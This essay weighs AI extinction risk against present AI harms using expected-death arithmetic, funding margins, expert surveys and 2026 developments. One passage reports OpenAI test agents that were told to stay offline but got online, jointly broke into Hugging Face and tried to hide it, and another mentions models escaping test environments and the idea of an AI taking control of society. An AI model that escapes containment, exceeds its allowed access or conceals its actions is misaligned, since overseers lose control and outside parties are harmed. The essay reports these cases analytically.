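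One objection is that the 1 in 1,000 figure has no sound basis, because there are no past human extinctions to count in the way an insurer counts house fires. Experts' estimates run from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), which would put the expected deaths anywhere from almost none to 7.9 billion. Even one person's estimates can vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% over 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and on another occasion that the risk was above 50%.

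Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this objection a more exact form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative when we don't know whether its true value is zero and more research might tell us. They argue that a 5% estimate of extinction mostly expresses ignorance about how AI works, and that governments should reduce this ignorance before they act on the number. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* rejects both a separate, lower-priority category for speculative risks and the idea that preparation can wait until a risk is more immediate.

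The reply is right that lacking a reliable probability of extinction is a poor reason to treat it as zero. Astronomers track an asteroid before they know whether it will hit the Earth. But ignorance doesn't justify assuming 10% either, and a minister can't divide a budget using a calculation that gives any answer from zero to billions.

A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to only eight expected deaths. Multiplying by the number of lives at stake therefore doesn't make every imaginable disaster a priority, though people sometimes object that it does. Their objection is stronger when the count includes everyone who might be born in the next million years, because even an extremely small probability can then outweigh every present harm. But the case for taking AI extinction seriously doesn't depend on counting future people.

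### What extra effort achieves

A more damaging objection is that the size of a risk doesn't show how much good anyone can do by working on it. What counts is how far the extra effort reduces the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and a donor has $100 million to spend on reducing it. The value of the gift depends almost entirely on a number that the calculation above leaves out:

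| Fall in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths prevented | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $125 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | $1.25 million |

If a malaria charity could save a life for $5,000, the gift to AI safety would be a far better use of the money in the first row and a worse one in the other two. The starting risk is 1 in 1,000 in all three rows. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and people who agree on that risk could choose different rows.

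Marcus would probably choose the bottom row or something below it. He argues that no AI safety work funded by people who fear extinction has produced a demonstrated solution to the central problem. If he is also right that their warnings enriched the AI companies, those warnings may have raised the risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has acknowledged that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence with human aims. That could be a sign that the money is achieving little, or a reason to spend more. Safety work may also have reduced the problem without solving it, since methods that catch some dangerous models are worth having even if they miss others.

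The value of extra effort also changes as a field grows. In 2015 hardly anyone worked on extinction from AI, so one more researcher might have made a large difference. AI safety funders are expected to give well over a billion dollars in 2026, so another million probably achieves less than it would have in 2015, unless the danger has grown as fast as the funding. This growth in funding therefore strengthens the critics' case on this one point, even if none of the money came from AI ethics.

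The same reasoning can be applied to talk as well as money. Suppose a year of extinction warnings diverts enough attention to cause harm as bad as 1,000 deaths. The warnings would break even if they reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 8 million, and any larger reduction would make them worthwhile. That threshold is very low, but no experiment could detect so small an effect or show that the warnings reduced the risk rather than raised it.

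### Claims that totals leave out

Counting expected deaths also omits most of what AI ethics is about. Someone who loses a job offer or a prison hearing because of a bad score does not die, so the harm isn't counted. Many people would object to including it by converting it into a fraction of a death. A court that relies on an unfair score wrongs the defendant, whose claim against the court is just as strong when other people face a larger danger.

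Some moral philosophers would go further and compare people one at a time. In the example, each of 8 billion people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying through extinction. A person who is certain to spend five years in prison because of a software error arguably has a stronger complaint than any one of them. The small risks add up to 8 million expected deaths, but no single person would suffer that total, and there might be no deaths.

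Defenders of the calculation can answer that the 8 billion include the defendant, and that a fair hearing would do the defendant little good if everyone died soon afterwards. People who don't add up lives can also worry about extinction. A 1 in 1,000 risk is more than most passengers would accept from an airline, and a company that imposes it on people without their consent may be wronging them too. The argument from present claims is a good reason for courts, regulators and lawyers to keep working on unfair decisions regardless of the totals. It is less useful to a foundation or newspaper that has no particular duty to either group and has to choose between them.

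### How remote the danger looks in 2026

When Andrew Ng compared fears about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, he assumed that the danger might be hundreds of years away, which would leave plenty of time to prepare later.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also treats superintelligence as remote, but he doesn't give dates. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that it is "many, many key technical innovations away". He sees the idea that AI will invent these innovations itself as a way for companies to avoid explaining how they would do it. His earlier essay *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* compares worrying about superintelligence to worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks, which he says he will do once someone convinces him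 that we are close to cloning dinosaurs.

Newport's comparison to cloning dinosaurs is imperfect because several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and there is no similar effort to clone dinosaurs. He also supported the comparison by saying that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, but by late 2026 leading models often completed programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress removes one of his reasons for thinking superintelligence is far away, though it doesn't prove that it is close.

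Companies now say that AI may soon speed up its own development. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, Anthropic revised its investor filing that autumn to warn that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Lawyers have reasons to include alarming warnings in such filings, and faster research is a long way from extinction. Two weeks later the same blogger, posting as Zvi (2026), wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not.

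Surveys of experts show uncertainty and disagreement. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 researchers and engineers, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) was too far away to be worth worrying about. A similar share, 43%, probably including many of the same respondents, thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks. Yet 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about such risks.

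Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those respondents may have thought that catastrophe could come from weaker AI, or that a few specialists should study a danger that everyone else can ignore. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the answers all predate the models of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what experts think now. But they do show that experts who thought the danger remote were a large minority even then.

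In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) breaks the outlook common in AI safety into three predictions: AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed, so a skeptic can accept that AI research is becoming more automated and still expect the rest to take decades.

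A danger only decades away, however, is too close to support Ng's argument. People now drafting AI laws may still be working in 2050, when such a danger might arrive, and governments routinely plan pensions and power stations that far ahead. It is still reasonable to predict that the danger probably won't arrive soon, but that prediction no longer justifies putting off all action.

### Whether "speculative" still separates the two harms

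In 2026, several AI companies disclosed incidents in which models under test broke into real systems outside the test. The best known, which Coxon cited on television, was at Hugging Face. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, adds that it involved a large group of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and had told them not to use the internet, but they got online, worked together on the break-in and tried to hide what they had done.

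OpenAI's own mistakes made this easier, and nobody died. But ten years earlier, a critic could have dismissed every part of the story as science fiction. The break-in was also a present harm to an actual company.

Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in copyright suits against AI companies, divides the scenario in a similar way. In *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), he responded to a newspaper article that imagined AI systems hacking their way out of containment and designing an unstoppable virus. He accepted that the hacking was plausible and already happening, but thought that science-fiction scenarios mainly express fear and don't point to realistic policies.

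This suggests that "speculative" describes some steps of the extinction scenario better than others. Companies have documented models disobeying instructions and escaping a test environment. No model has kept control of outside systems for long against determined opposition, and none has come close to threatening humanity. Marcus complains that nobody has convincingly explained the final step, how a superintelligence would kill every last person, and these incidents don't explain it either.

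Some claims about present harms are also speculative. A researcher can show that a program gave an applicant a low score, but the claim that AI-made misinformation will destroy democracy is a forecast, as are most estimates of how many jobs AI will eliminate. Grunewald preferred to distinguish well-grounded risks from uncertain ones, regardless of when they might occur. By that standard, the risk of an AI system breaking into a company's computers is now well-grounded, like that of biased hiring software, while the collapse of democracy is more uncertain and closer to extinction.

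The journalist Kelsey Piper has remarked that critics' list of AI's "real" problems has changed over time. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, is a good example. Duncan, a software engineer, denies that rogue superintelligence is the risk worth worrying about. He is concerned instead about cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure and about companies that use fear to shut others out of the technology. An attack that cut off a country's electricity or water would be far closer to the disasters AI safety researchers study than to the risk scores of 2016. Critics might fairly reply that the list changed because the technology did, and that a person who worried about the wrong thing in 2016 can be right in 2026. But if a speculative risk can become a real problem within ten years, being speculative now is a weak reason to neglect it.

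By September 2026, some writers on the left, where the distraction argument has many supporters, had given up the premise that extinction is unlikely or remote. Phillips's essay defended a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligence. It first appeared in Jacobin, which had called extinction a fantasy that same month. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

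### Rapid progress without superintelligence

Skeptics can accept that AI is powerful and will keep improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will end in superintelligence. They expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organizations than on the technology.

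Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Many enthusiasts ignore such bottlenecks because they expect superintelligence to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the industry's fiercest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

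They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's very fast progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on messy, open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt original AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If self-improvement depends on open-ended research, it may be slower than one would predict from scores on programming tests. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so their skepticism is easier to disprove than Newport's.

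The main question is whether the same bottlenecks would restrain an AI system that had escaped human control. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without seeking approval. However, breaking into a computer has a clear test of success. Taking control of a society is much more open-ended, because it would mean managing supply chains, armies and millions of uncooperative people for years. AI Futures Project, which disputes the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly, would expect a sufficiently capable system to succeed at that too.

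This is a better case against expecting imminent extinction than any that critics made in 2015, but it gives little support to the distraction argument. Narayanan had dropped that argument by then, and his work had moved towards later risks. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they would write less about AI's present effects and more about its medium-term future. They now recommend a broad set of defenses, of which aligning AI with human aims is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from damage. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a rogue model.

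### More capable AI and larger present harms

As AI becomes more capable, extinction looks less remote, but present harms also grow. A model that writes better software can replace more programmers and help more criminals. Mowshowitz noted in November that the model GLM 5.3 had been able to compromise Firefox.

A month later, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that American security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after recent advances in code-breaking and computer security. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and private messages. If criminals learned to break it before organizations replaced it, the resulting harm could be explained without a theory of superintelligence.

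Evidence of rapid AI progress doesn't automatically strengthen the case for moving attention from present harms to extinction. Suppose better models raise the chance of extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and also make fraud, surveillance and job loss ten times as damaging. Both problems are then ten times as large, so their relative size hasn't changed. But both have a stronger claim on attention that currently goes to subjects other than AI.
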